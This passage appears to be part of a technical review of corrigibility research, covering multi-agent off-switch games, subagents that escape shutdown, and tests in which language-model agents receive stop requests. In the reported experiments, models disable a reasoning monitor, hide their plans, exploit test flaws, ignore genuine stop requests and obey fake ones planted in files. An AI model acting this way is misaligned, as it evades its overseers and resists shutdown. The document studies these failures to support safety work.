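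In some of these games, as with the old code in the file-deletion example, the best policies have the assistant act without asking, even though the human is rational and shares its goal.

Giving the human more information doesn't always help. In a variant of the file-deletion game, her computer runs one of three operating system versions, and the assistant has written one of two kinds of code. She sees the version and the assistant sees the code. All six combinations are equally likely.

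| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should ask every time. She will approve on version 2.0 and refuse otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also approve on version 1.1. This works well for code B, because she still avoids the loss of 5 on version 1.0. But the same choices are wrong for code A, which is harmful on 1.1 and useful on 1.0, and she can't see which code she is approving.

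The assistant therefore does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. This raises the average to 1.33, while asking about both would give 1.17. Because the human knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the question that it has code B. For this reason, Garber and colleagues describe waiting as an implicit form of communication.

The assistant could instead tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if it can report everything it has observed without penalty, some optimal policy has it ask every time. But they also find that a limited ability to communicate can make it ask less often than if it couldn't communicate at all.

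The next table adapts the example in their proof to hotel rooms. The helper knows which room is available and Alice knows what kind of trip she is taking, with all twelve combinations equally likely. (In the published example, always asking ties with the policy that asks less often. Changing one payoff from 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie.)

| Alice's trip | Sea-view room | Room by the station | Plain room |
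|---|---|---|---|
| Beach holiday | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Work trip | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Tight budget | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Someone else is paying | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the helper can't describe the room, it should always ask. Alice will approve only when someone else is paying, which gives an average payoff of 2.5. If the helper can show her a red or green light when it asks, it does best to use red for the sea-view room and green for the room by the station, and to book the plain room without asking. This gives an average of about 3.29, slightly more than the 3.25 it could get by asking about all three rooms. With a third colour, it would do best to ask every time again, for an average of about 3.46.

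With only two colours, the plain room would have to share a colour with another room, and Alice couldn't tell which of the two she was approving. The helper keeps the colours for the rooms where a mistake would lose 10 and books the plain room without asking her, because a mistake there would lose at most 1. Garber and colleagues' proof involves a family of such games. In some of them, adding one possible message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

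Messages from the human can have the opposite effect. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, letting her send one yes-or-no message before the assistant moves raises how often it asks from 20% of cases to 40%, and the average payoff from 1 to 1.3. But if she can tell the assistant everything she has observed, it no longer needs to ask.

Another difficulty arises when the human doesn't treat the assistant's decision to ask her as information. In one example, her average payoff is 0.33 if she observes the situation in detail and 0.5 if she observes only part of it. The extra detail leads her to refuse an action that would have been good in the cases where the assistant would otherwise have asked her. An assistant that could choose how much to show her would then have a reason to show her less, even though it wanted the best result for her.

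Garber and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may not be common in practice. The best policies are also hard to find. Deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. Real assistants and humans may therefore not follow the best policies. The researchers also warn that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the human wants. If it does, an assistant that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff could be acting against her wishes.

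### What this means for a helper with private information

None of these games includes a builder, so any conclusion about helpers is an inference from them. A builder that knows nothing relevant beyond what a rational Alice knows loses nothing by always deferring to her. If it creates a helper that learns things she doesn't know, the helper and Alice are playing the partially observable game, and always deferring to her may no longer be the helper's best policy.

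More information doesn't always lead to less deference, though. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant has some information about how many bugs there are.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

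All six combinations are equally likely. An assistant that can't tell "some" bugs from "many" does best to ask only when there are few bugs and go ahead otherwise. An assistant that can tell them apart also asks when there are some bugs, because it can separate the cases where an expert would want to refuse from those where everyone would approve. It asks two thirds of the time instead of one third, and the average payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.83.

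The hotel example shows when a helper's private information would reduce deference. Suppose Alice knows how much she would like the hotel as advertised, a value between −40 and 60. The helper inspects the building and is equally likely to find it better than advertised, which adds 30 to the value, or worse, which subtracts 30. Alice can't check for herself.

| Helper's policy | Value to the builder when asking is free |
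|---|---|
| Always ask, without reporting the inspection | 18 |
| Book after good news, ask after bad news | 22.25 |
| Always ask, and report the inspection | 22.5 |

If the helper always asks but reports nothing, Alice can only judge the hotel as advertised, and the inspection is wasted. If it asks only after bad news, she can infer from being asked that the building is worse than advertised, and she approves only if she would still like it. After good news, the value lies between −10 and 90, the same range as for the confident robot, so the helper loses little by booking without asking her.

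When there is no penalty for asking, the best helper tells Alice what it has found and lets her decide. It beats the helper that asks only after bad news by just 0.25, because Alice would refuse few of the bookings that follow good news. Once the penalty for asking exceeds half a unit, the builder prefers the helper that books after good news, even though that helper could have told Alice everything.

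This preference arises because the off-switch game gives the builder a single objective, which makes deference depend on its expected value. The builder therefore wants its helper to keep Alice informed only as long as the benefit of her answer outweighs the downside of getting it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi avoids this by making deference a separate objective that takes priority over the task.

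## If the builder and its helpers each defer alone, do they defer together?

A builder may keep working after it creates a helper, and the value of what one does can depend on what the other does. For example, a hotel booking and a restaurant booking next door may be worth more to Alice together than separately, while two hotel bookings for the same night are worth less. So an agent that would let Alice decide if it were working alone might choose differently when another agent is also working.

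In the multi-agent off-switch game of Agrawal and colleagues, several agents answer to one human. Each agent has its own action and the usual three moves, and the agents choose at the same time. If only the first agent's action goes ahead, the result is worth U₁. If only the second's does, it is worth U₂. If both do, it is worth f(U₁, U₂), where f is a rule for combining the two values. The agents and the human receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the others believe.

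The human knows the true values but doesn't always choose the best option. She chooses among the options the agents have left open, and the more an option is worth, the more likely she is to pick it. For example, if the first agent acts and the second waits, she can add the second action or leave it out, but she can't undo the first.

An agent defers alone if it would wait when all the others had switched off. For a group to defer together, everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent expects to gain by changing only its own move. There must also be no other equilibrium in which some agent does better by acting or switching off than it would by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues consider only pure equilibria, in which agents don't choose their moves at random.

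### When the values add up

Suppose first that f(U₁, U₂) = U₁ + U₂, so each action is worth the same whether or not the other goes ahead. Here Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that defer alone also defer together (Theorem 2). Each agent prefers to wait whatever the other does, and if each strictly prefers to wait when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for both to wait.

The proof depends on the noisy human picking each option with a probability proportional to e^(value/β). If both agents wait, her options are worth 0, U₁, U₂ and U₁ + U₂, so their weights are 1, w₁, w₂ and w₁w₂, where w₁ = e^(U₁/β) and w₂ = e^(U₂/β). These weights add up to (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂), so choosing among the four options is the same as making two separate yes-or-no decisions, one about each action. The second agent's action therefore adds the same amount to the average payoff whichever move the first agent makes,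 and doesn't affect which move is best for the first agent.

The same argument works for any beliefs and any number of agents. If a builder books Alice's hotel while a helper orders tyres for her car, neither has to think about the other. Suppose each purchase is worth between −40 and 60 to her and β is 10. Waiting is then worth about 16.5 per purchase, or 33 in total, compared with 20 in total if both agents go ahead without asking.

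### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues' main example of failure is a firm with two possible advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. A marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without her. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the result is worth 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign (mean 0.48) and pessimistic about the other (mean −0.48). All the variances and β are 1.

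Each cell of the table shows the first agent's expected payoff, followed by the second agent's.

| First agent's move | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent defers when the other has scrapped its campaign. In that case, the first expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, and the second also chooses to wait. But in the only pure equilibrium, both launch without asking the manager.

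Suppose both agents plan to wait. The first can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. If it does, the second can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. The first then expects −0.10, but going back to waiting would lower that to −0.18. Both agents now expect less than if both had waited, but neither can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own move.

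The agents launch because the manager might make a mistake. Once the second agent launches, the first can't stop its campaign, and expects that campaign to lose 0.48 if it runs alone. Splitting the budget would reduce the expected loss to about 0.10. If the first agent waits, the manager might mistakenly run only the second campaign instead of splitting the budget. The first agent launches to prevent this, and the second has the same reason to launch.

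The example also works with means further below 0.5, the limit for deferring alone. The published formulas imply that if each agent's mean is m for its own campaign and −m for the other, both launching is an equilibrium for any m above 0.3. At some of these lower values, both waiting may also be an equilibrium, so whether the agents defer could depend on what each expects the other to do.

### What each action adds

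To work out when an agent will wait after another has acted, Agrawal and colleagues look at what its action would add:

z = f(U₁, U₂) − U₂

If the second agent acts, the result is already worth U₂. The human then decides only whether to add z, so the first agent waits if and only if a lone agent whose action is worth z, with the same beliefs about z, would wait. This is called the marginal contribution principle.

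A lone agent with bell-curve beliefs waits when its mean is within σ²/(2β) of zero. In the advertising example, z is 0.4(U₁ − U₂) for the first agent, with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The mean is above the limit of 0.16, so the agent launches. When it was alone, its mean of 0.48 was within the limit of 0.5, so it waited. Multiplying a difference by 0.4 multiplies its mean by 0.4 but its variance by 0.16, so the limit falls faster than the mean. Less now depends on the manager's decision, and a noisy manager makes more mistakes when less is at stake.

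Failure can occur even if f is almost additive. Suppose f(U₁, U₂) = U₁ + U₂ + 0.15, where 0.15 is a small bonus for running both actions. If β is 1 and the value of an agent's action has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1, the limit is 0.5, so the agent waits when it is alone. But once the other agent has acted, this agent's action would also bring the bonus. This raises the mean of z to 0.55, which is above the limit, so the agent acts without asking.

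A helper may face this choice after its builder has finished. Suppose Alice has approved the hotel, the builder has booked it, and a helper is considering a restaurant. The helper believes the restaurant alone is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. With β at 10, the limit is 11.25. The mean is below the limit, so the helper would ask Alice. If the restaurant is worth an extra 2 because it is next to the hotel, the mean rises to 12 and the helper books it without asking.

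If the helper were as uncertain about the restaurant as the builder originally was about the hotel, with a variance of about 833, it would stop asking only if the bonus exceeded 31. A more certain helper has less reason to ask to begin with, and a smaller interaction with someone else's work can remove that reason.

### The part played by the human's mistakes

None of these failures can happen if the human is rational and asking her is free. The table shows the first agent's payoffs when the human always picks the best option left open to her.

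| Second agent's move | First agent acts | First agent waits | First agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | f(U₁, U₂) | larger of U₂ and f(U₁, U₂) | U₂ |
| Waits | larger of U₁ and f(U₁, U₂) | largest of 0, U₁, U₂ and f(U₁, U₂) | larger of 0 and U₂ |
| Switches off | U₁ | larger of 0 and U₁ | 0 |

In every row, waiting does at least as well as acting or switching off, because when the first agent waits, the human keeps every option she would have in either case. Agrawal and colleagues draw this conclusion for agents that know all the values. But the comparison holds for every possible set of values, so it also holds on average for any beliefs and any rule f. The same argument covers larger groups, so if the human is rational, a builder and any number of helpers can all wait without losing anything.

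Giving a noisy human an extra option also gives her an extra chance to make a mistake. In the advertising example, suppose the second agent launches. The first agent then expects −0.18 from waiting if the manager is noisy and about −0.01 if she is rational. It expects −0.10 from launching either way, so it would do better to launch than to wait for a noisy manager, but it would wait for a rational one.

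If asking lowers the payoff, that can have the same effect as noise. Suppose Alice is rational and the restaurant alone is worth between −40 and 60 to her, so Δ, the most the helper would give up to ask, is 8. If the hotel next door is already booked and having both is worth an extra 20, the restaurant adds between −20 and 80, and Δ falls to 2. If asking lowers the payoff by 3, the helper then books the restaurant without asking. The argument can also fail if the helper has seen something Alice hasn't, as in the games of Garber and colleagues.

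### If the builder copies its beliefs

The advertising agents disagree about which campaign is better, but a builder can avoid such disagreement by copying its own beliefs into its helper. If the first agent builds the second this way, both judge every outcome by the first number in each cell of the advertising table. The highest of these numbers is 0.49, which they get when the first agent waits and the second scraps its campaign. That pair of choices is now the only pure equilibrium.

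Neither agent now bypasses the manager, but they still don't defer together. If the first agent had scrapped its campaign, the second would have waited, expecting 0.01 instead of 0. But the first agent waits, so the second scraps its own campaign to keep the manager from choosing it by mistake. If that campaign was the better one, the manager has lost the chance to run it. The builder expects 0.49 with or without this helper, so it gains nothing from building it.

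Copying the builder's beliefs into its helper doesn't guarantee that the two will defer together, even if each would defer alone. Agents with the same beliefs and a shared goal rank every combination of moves in the same way. The highest-ranked combination is always an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its move alone, but it may be one in which both act. Suppose the builder and helper each have an action with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1, β is 1, and running both actions adds 0.15. Each would wait if it were alone, but together they expect 0.95 if both act and only about 0.93 if both wait, and both acting is an equilibrium. These results come from applying the published payoffs and formulas to copied beliefs.

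Agrawal and colleagues also plot the case where each agent considers the two campaigns equally good on average, but the agents disagree about how good. The budget is again split 40/60. No agent acts without the human in any pure equilibrium in this plot. But some agents that would wait if they were alone switch themselves off while the other waits, and for some beliefs there is no pure equilibrium. When each agent instead rates its own campaign and the other's differently, as in the main example, some plotted cases have both an equilibrium where the two agents act and one where they wait.

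They say they also found failures with many other combining rules, including taking the larger or smaller of the two values, and conclude that such failures are the norm. The paper doesn't include the plots for those other rules, so this claim is harder to assess than the worked examples. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites the result as an example of a group lacking a safety property that its members have, though his post comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Hammond also works.

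### Two robots and an attacker

An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), also looks at two agents that share their beliefs. Each agent has two ordinary moves and a third that lets a human choose between those two. The human makes the best choice with probability p and the worst choice otherwise, whatever the stakes. The paper sets out a general framework and then works through two special cases.

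In the first case, two robots share a goal and a belief about the human's preferences. For example, two industrial robots might be unsure which of them should process each of two resources. Either the first robot should take the first resource and the second robot the other, or they should swap. In either situation, each robot's best move doesn't depend on what the other does. The researchers find that both robots ask if they are uncertain enough about the situation and the human is reliable enough. If the two situations are equally likely, the published payoffs imply that both ask when p is above two thirds.

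This agrees with Theorem 2, although the model of human error is different. In both cases, the difference in payoff between a robot's two moves doesn't depend on what the other robot does, so the payoffs are additive.

The result is less predictable when the robots are unsure whether their interests conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues model robots that think they may be in a game where their interests conflict and each one's best move depends on the other's. For some beliefs about how likely this is, a robot asks more often as the human becomes less reliable. Both robots still always ask for a range of other beliefs. A builder and helper with the same goal would avoid this conflict, but it might arise if the builder failed to pass on its goal.

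The second case has a defender and an attacker, as in computer security. Only the defender can ask the human, who sees the attacker's move and knows the payoffs. The attacker doesn't know that she is involved. The defender asks if this is worth more than either of its ordinary moves, given its beliefs about the payoffs and the attack. Three corollaries show how its choice depends on the human:

| Human's reliability | What the defender does |
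|---|---|
| Always makes the best choice (p = 1) | asks if it is unsure which of its own moves is better |
| Chooses at random (p = 0.5) | is at best indifferent to asking |
| Always makes the worst choice (p = 0) | never has a reason to ask |

This is close to the original off-switch game, because only one of the two agents has to defer. Averaged over many pairs of possible games, the defender is more willing to ask an unreliable human when it is less sure which game it is in. With three ordinary moves instead of two, it still asks under some conditions, but the human's mistakes discourage it more.

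The robots' beliefs are fixed in both cases. Dable-Heath and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that two robots that learned from the human's choices would come to agree on what she wants and then stop asking her, unless she was perfectly rational. The researchers suggest limiting how far the robots' beliefs can move from where they started, but the robots would then learn less about the people they work for.

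### When one agent builds the other

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the agents' beliefs are fixed, that they can't communicate, that neither has authority over the other, and that both choose at once. But a builder chooses its helper's beliefs, can give it instructions, and may move first. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a builder and its helper will defer together. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication and authority could make failures more or less likely, and that an agent that moves first might be able to show that it is willing to wait.

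The advertising table shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the agents keep their original, conflicting beliefs, but the first agent is the builder and moves first. If the builder waits, handing its decision to the manager with no way to take it back, the helper does best to wait too, because it expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching. The builder does choose to wait, because it expects 0.39 from waiting, 0.01 from scrapping its campaign and −0.10 from launching, which would lead the helper to launch too.

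The result changes if the second agent is the builder and moves first, even though the beliefs and payoffs stay the same. The builder does best by launching; its helper then launches too, and the builder expects 0.10. If the builder waited, the helper would still launch, and the builder would expect only 0.03. The manager therefore has no say over either campaign.

A builder could also keep the agents from interfering with each other by combining both campaigns into one plan for the manager to accept or reject. That would leave only one decision, as in the original off-switch game. Under the first agent's beliefs, the plan has a mean of about −0.10 and a variance of 0.52. The limit is 0.26, so the builder would wait for the manager. But the manager could no longer choose one campaign without the other, and the plan would be worth only about 0.07 to the builder, compared with 0.49 for asking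 about its own campaign alone.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the combined value of different agents' actions is close to the sum of their separate values. A builder could do this by giving helpers tasks that don't affect one another, such as the hotel and the tyres, and leaving related bookings to one agent. Under Theorem 2, each helper that defers alone will then defer in the group too, even if Alice makes mistakes.

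## Can deference be required of every helper instead?

So far the builder has created a deferring helper only when it expected this to be better for Alice. The builder's designers could instead require every helper to defer, by writing this into the builder's goal or into the way it launches other agents. The builder would then create helpers that Alice can stop, even if it saw no benefit in giving her that ability.

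Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made deference in helpers a separate requirement. It is one of five conditions they list for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no reason either to prevent the press or to cause it. It should create subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too. In all other respects it should pursue its normal goal. The researchers knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

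### Why indifference doesn't carry over to helpers

The condition on new agents doesn't follow from the others. Soares and colleagues show this with "utility indifference", a method of making an agent neutral about its button. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores outcomes by its normal goal. If someone does, it uses a separate shutdown goal and adds a correction:

correction = E[normal score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if someone presses]

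The agent then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. But the correction also cancels any penalty for building a helper that can't be stopped. If an unstoppable booking helper is slightly quicker to write, and so worth 0.01 more under the normal goal, the agent will build it even if it scores −1,000 under the shutdown goal.

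| Helper | Score if nobody presses | Shutdown score | Correction | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Unstoppable | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent builds the unstoppable helper no matter how small the gain or how large the penalty. In their example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt when someone presses the button. The hotel robot, by contrast, would give up as much as 8 to link its helper to Alice's switch.

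Soares and colleagues doubted that directly penalising an agent for creating agents without shutdown buttons would work, because an agent that still stood to gain from such a helper would have a reason to look for one that the penalty didn't cover. They also found it hard to say how much effort an agent should put into keeping its helpers stoppable. If there were no limit on that effort, the agent might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

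*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* claims that its agent meets all five conditions, using the extra correction that rules out the unstoppable assembly line. Its proofs cover only universes without forces hostile enough to break the safety layer. It also cites a later paper describing an agent that meets all the conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

### Putting deference above the task

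Nayebi gives the assistant five objectives instead of one, in a version of the partially observable off-switch game where the assistant can also send messages to the human.

| Priority | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait for the human | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| 2 | Keep the switch working | 0, minus any change in the chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Tell the truth | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
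| 4 | Avoid side effects | 0, minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether shutdown is still possible |
| 5 | Do the task | the value to the human, between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one. In the hotel example, if B is 60 and the side-effect score is always 0 or −1, weights of 243, 123, 122, 121 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then scores 486 more than acting before truthfulness, side effects and the booking are counted, and those three together can favour acting by at most 485.

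So the robot always waits, whatever it believes about the hotel and however often Alice makes mistakes. It waits even when asking costs 12, although it estimates that waiting leaves Alice with 6 on average instead of 10.

An agent that waits for the human can still use its private information by reporting it. In the file-deletion example, always asking is worth 2 if the assistant tells the human which code it has, compared with the 1.75 it could get without messages. Nayebi's agent has a reason to tell her, because it picks the message that helps the task most from the true ones with the least side effects.

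### Inheritance by definition

To cover helpers, Nayebi extends the game to many rounds and adds a move called "spawn", which launches a new process with given code, model weights or instructions. An agent counts as corrigible only if every subagent it spawns, and every subagent further down the chain, shuts down on request and doesn't interfere with the switch.

Helpers meet this condition because Nayebi defines the spawn move so that each new process inherits the five objectives. The builder has no other option, whereas the hotel robot chose to copy its beliefs. If the builder could also launch a helper with only the task objective, its own top objective wouldn't prevent this, because that objective scores only the builder's moves. The builder would have to wait for Alice to approve the launch, but it would get a full score for waiting whatever the helper did afterwards.

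Nayebi's February 2026 version adds a side-effect measure that discourages the agent from changing its own objectives. A designer could perhaps add a similar measure for helpers, but would then need to define what counts as a helper.

The rule can also burden Alice with repeated questions in a long chain. Launching a helper is itself an action, so each agent has to ask her before it launches the next, and the last has to ask before it books. If she judges every request by whether she would like the hotel, an arrangement with a builder and three helpers is worth 18 − 2.8c to her, where c is her loss from answering one question. She answers once for certain and three more times if she approves. When c is 2, the arrangement is worth 12.4, compared with 16 if she is asked only once. When c is above about 2.9, booking without asking would be better for her.

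### How patient can the agent be?

Nayebi's Theorem 3 covers agents that learn the five objectives imperfectly and plan imperfectly over many rounds. It puts an upper limit on the probability that such an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But it applies only to agents that care very little about the future.

Let γ be the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later. Waiting now improves the agent's score in this round, but it may change what happens later. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every later round goes from the best possible score to the worst. The guaranteed improvements from waiting, telling the truth and avoiding side effects must therefore each exceed

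ε₀ = 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ / (1 − γ)

where α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order of priority. Avoiding side effects is guaranteed to improve the score by at most α₄. Since α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, ε₀ is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ). The condition can hold only if 8γ is less than 1 − γ, which means that γ must be below 1/9. Meeting the condition for all three improvements at once lowers the limit to 1/11.

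These limits are this report's own calculations from the published conditions, which are the same in the 2026 version. In the appendix to the longer version, Nayebi says that γ can be as high as 1/3 if the designer makes α₄ large enough, but overlooks that raising α₄ also requires raising the three weights above it.

For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. If the designer caps the size of each round's total reward at M, the agent can gain at most 2M from one better move but could still lose 2Mγ/(1 − γ) in later rounds, so the condition fails whenever γ is 1/2 or more.

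With γ at 1/11, a reward three rounds away counts for less than a thousandth of the same reward now. Such an agent would be little use for arranging a trip that takes dozens of steps. Theorem 3 doesn't show that a patient agent with the same objectives would defer, but it still might, and a less pessimistic proof might show that it would.

The limit on failures also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. A violation in a late round barely lowers the discounted total, so even a slightly imperfect planner could commit one. When γ is below 1/11, the formula multiplies the agent's combined errors by more than 16,000 over five rounds and by more than 2.5 billion over ten.

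Theorem 3 also guarantees that the human is at least as well off as if she had shut the agent down immediately, but only if the task is worth B, its maximum possible value, in every round. Even then, the formula allows no error.

### Checking a helper that someone has altered

A helper may inherit the right objectives and lose them later, for example if an attacker overwrites them. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the corrigibility conditions.

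Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could take any computer program and build a helper that runs it, does nothing else while it is running, and misbehaves if it ever finishes. Checking the helper would therefore show whether the program finishes. Turing proved that no general method can determine this, so the checker can't exist. For instance, a helper could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and, if it found one, book a hotel without asking Alice. Nobody knows whether such a number exists.

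Nayebi takes this as a reason to require at launch that helpers inherit deference. The proof doesn't show that this requirement is necessary, because a builder could use only designs simple enough to verify instead of judging every conceivable helper. Nayebi mentions this option but thinks people are unlikely to accept such restrictions.

Checking becomes feasible if the checker looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It can then simulate the helper many times and count the runs that contain a violation. Nayebi proves that this takes a manageable amount of computing time, even with noise added to the results to protect private data.

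Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the limit, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4. A helper that books without asking in one run out of ten would usually pass. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, a checker would need about 3,000 runs without a violation, and more if the results were noisy. No number of runs would catch a helper that misbehaves only after the last simulated step.

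### A goal that accepts changes

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to alter almost any goal so that an agent has no reason to resist changes to it, including shutdown. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if an agent with that goal would act the same way even if it knew that requests through approved channels would never change the goal. A corrigible goal is recursively corrigible if any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

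The method begins by letting the agent refuse any request without penalty, so it has nothing to gain from preventing requests. The designer then rewards each action according to how well the agent would be expected to achieve the original goal if it took that action and refused all requests. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. It receives the reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards.

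For example, suppose a hotel booking is worth 10 points under a helper's original goal, disabling Alice's switch subtracts 1 point, and there is a 50% chance that she will try to stop the booking.

| Helper's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Book, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Book, stop if asked | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the switch and book, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and book, stop if asked | 9 | 9 + δ |

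With the transformed goal, the helper starts the booking and stops if Alice asks. It doesn't wait for her approval, so it takes none of her time when she has no objection, but she has to notice a bad booking before it goes through.

The same method can't be applied to helpers unchanged, because an agent might avoid creating a corrigible helper on the grounds that people could later change the helper's goal. Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse requests on behalf of all its descendants as well as itself, and rewards it as if it had refused them. Hudson also penalizes the agent for creating any agent whose goal isn't recursively corrigible, by more than it could gain from doing so.

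The penalty works only if designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson assumes they do and leaves a full definition to others, but suggests that for now they could count any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This definition would miss an assistant that launches a helper by writing instructions for an existing model, because the assistant doesn't train anything. Hudson rejects a similar list of forbidden actions for the agent's own shutdown, arguing that people can't specify every way to block a shutdown request. A list of ways to create an agent could have gaps too, and the agent would still have a reason to use them.

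Hudson proves that the extended method produces a recursively corrigible goal with no loss of performance as long as nobody requests a change. However, the proof measures that loss against the goal after the penalty has been added. The penalised goal already rules out an unstoppable helper, so if one would be worth 12 and the best stoppable helper 10, the measured loss doesn't include the difference of 2.

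The experiments test the basic method on single agents. In one simulated grid world, the agent was meant to accept shutdown requests from an approved source and disable only an unapproved source. The transformed goal usually produced this behaviour, while standard training, extra rewards for shutdown and hard-coded acceptance almost never did.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions gave them the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests about 90% of the time. None of the experiments in the main text has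 an agent create another agent, so they don't test the extension to helpers.

### What if the helper is wrong about Alice?

The earlier example of a wrongly sharpened helper shows what a requirement can add. That helper believed an action was worth about 3 to Alice when it was worth −5, with β at 1. The next table compares three ways to build that helper, ignoring any asking cost. In the third, Alice has a 70% chance of noticing the action in time to decide whether to stop it.

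| Helper | Average result when it is wrong | Average loss when its beliefs are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own estimate | −5 | 0 |
| Must always wait | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Goes ahead but accepts a stop request | −1.5 | 0.10 |

If the helper's beliefs are either correct or contain this particular error, requiring it to wait is worthwhile when the chance of the error is above about 3%. A builder that trusted its own beliefs would usually put that chance much lower, so it wouldn't choose the requirement itself, and people would have to impose it.

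The value of requiring helpers to wait for a human's answer depends on how well the human decides. In one of Nayebi's examples, an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent meets all the conditions for corrigibility in that game but still leaves her worse off than switching off would. Alice benefits on average only if she refuses whenever she expects going ahead to be worse than switching off.

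The designer's task also changes. Nayebi's agent can defer without sensible starting beliefs about what Alice wants, but it needs a reliable signal for each of its five objectives. A sign error in the deference objective would make the agent avoid waiting, and every helper would inherit the error. Hudson's method needs approved channels for requests, a way to refuse them without loss, and a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. It can work even if the agent's original goal is badly wrong, but Hudson warns that such an agent might do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop.

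### Do language-model agents stop when told?

Nayebi says the design isn't ready to apply directly to current language models. Today's agents mostly receive a stop request as text and must decide how to respond. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested their responses by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points in each recording. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator.

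Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish their work.

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files and other data that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. A helper that hears from Alice only through its builder must also decide whether a message really came from her.

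Each of these tests involved one agent, so they don't show whether an agent would pass a stop request on to helpers it had launched. Sending the request directly to every helper would avoid relying on that agent, but some helpers might still keep working. If ten helpers each had a 3.6% chance of ignoring the request, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one kept working would be about 31%.
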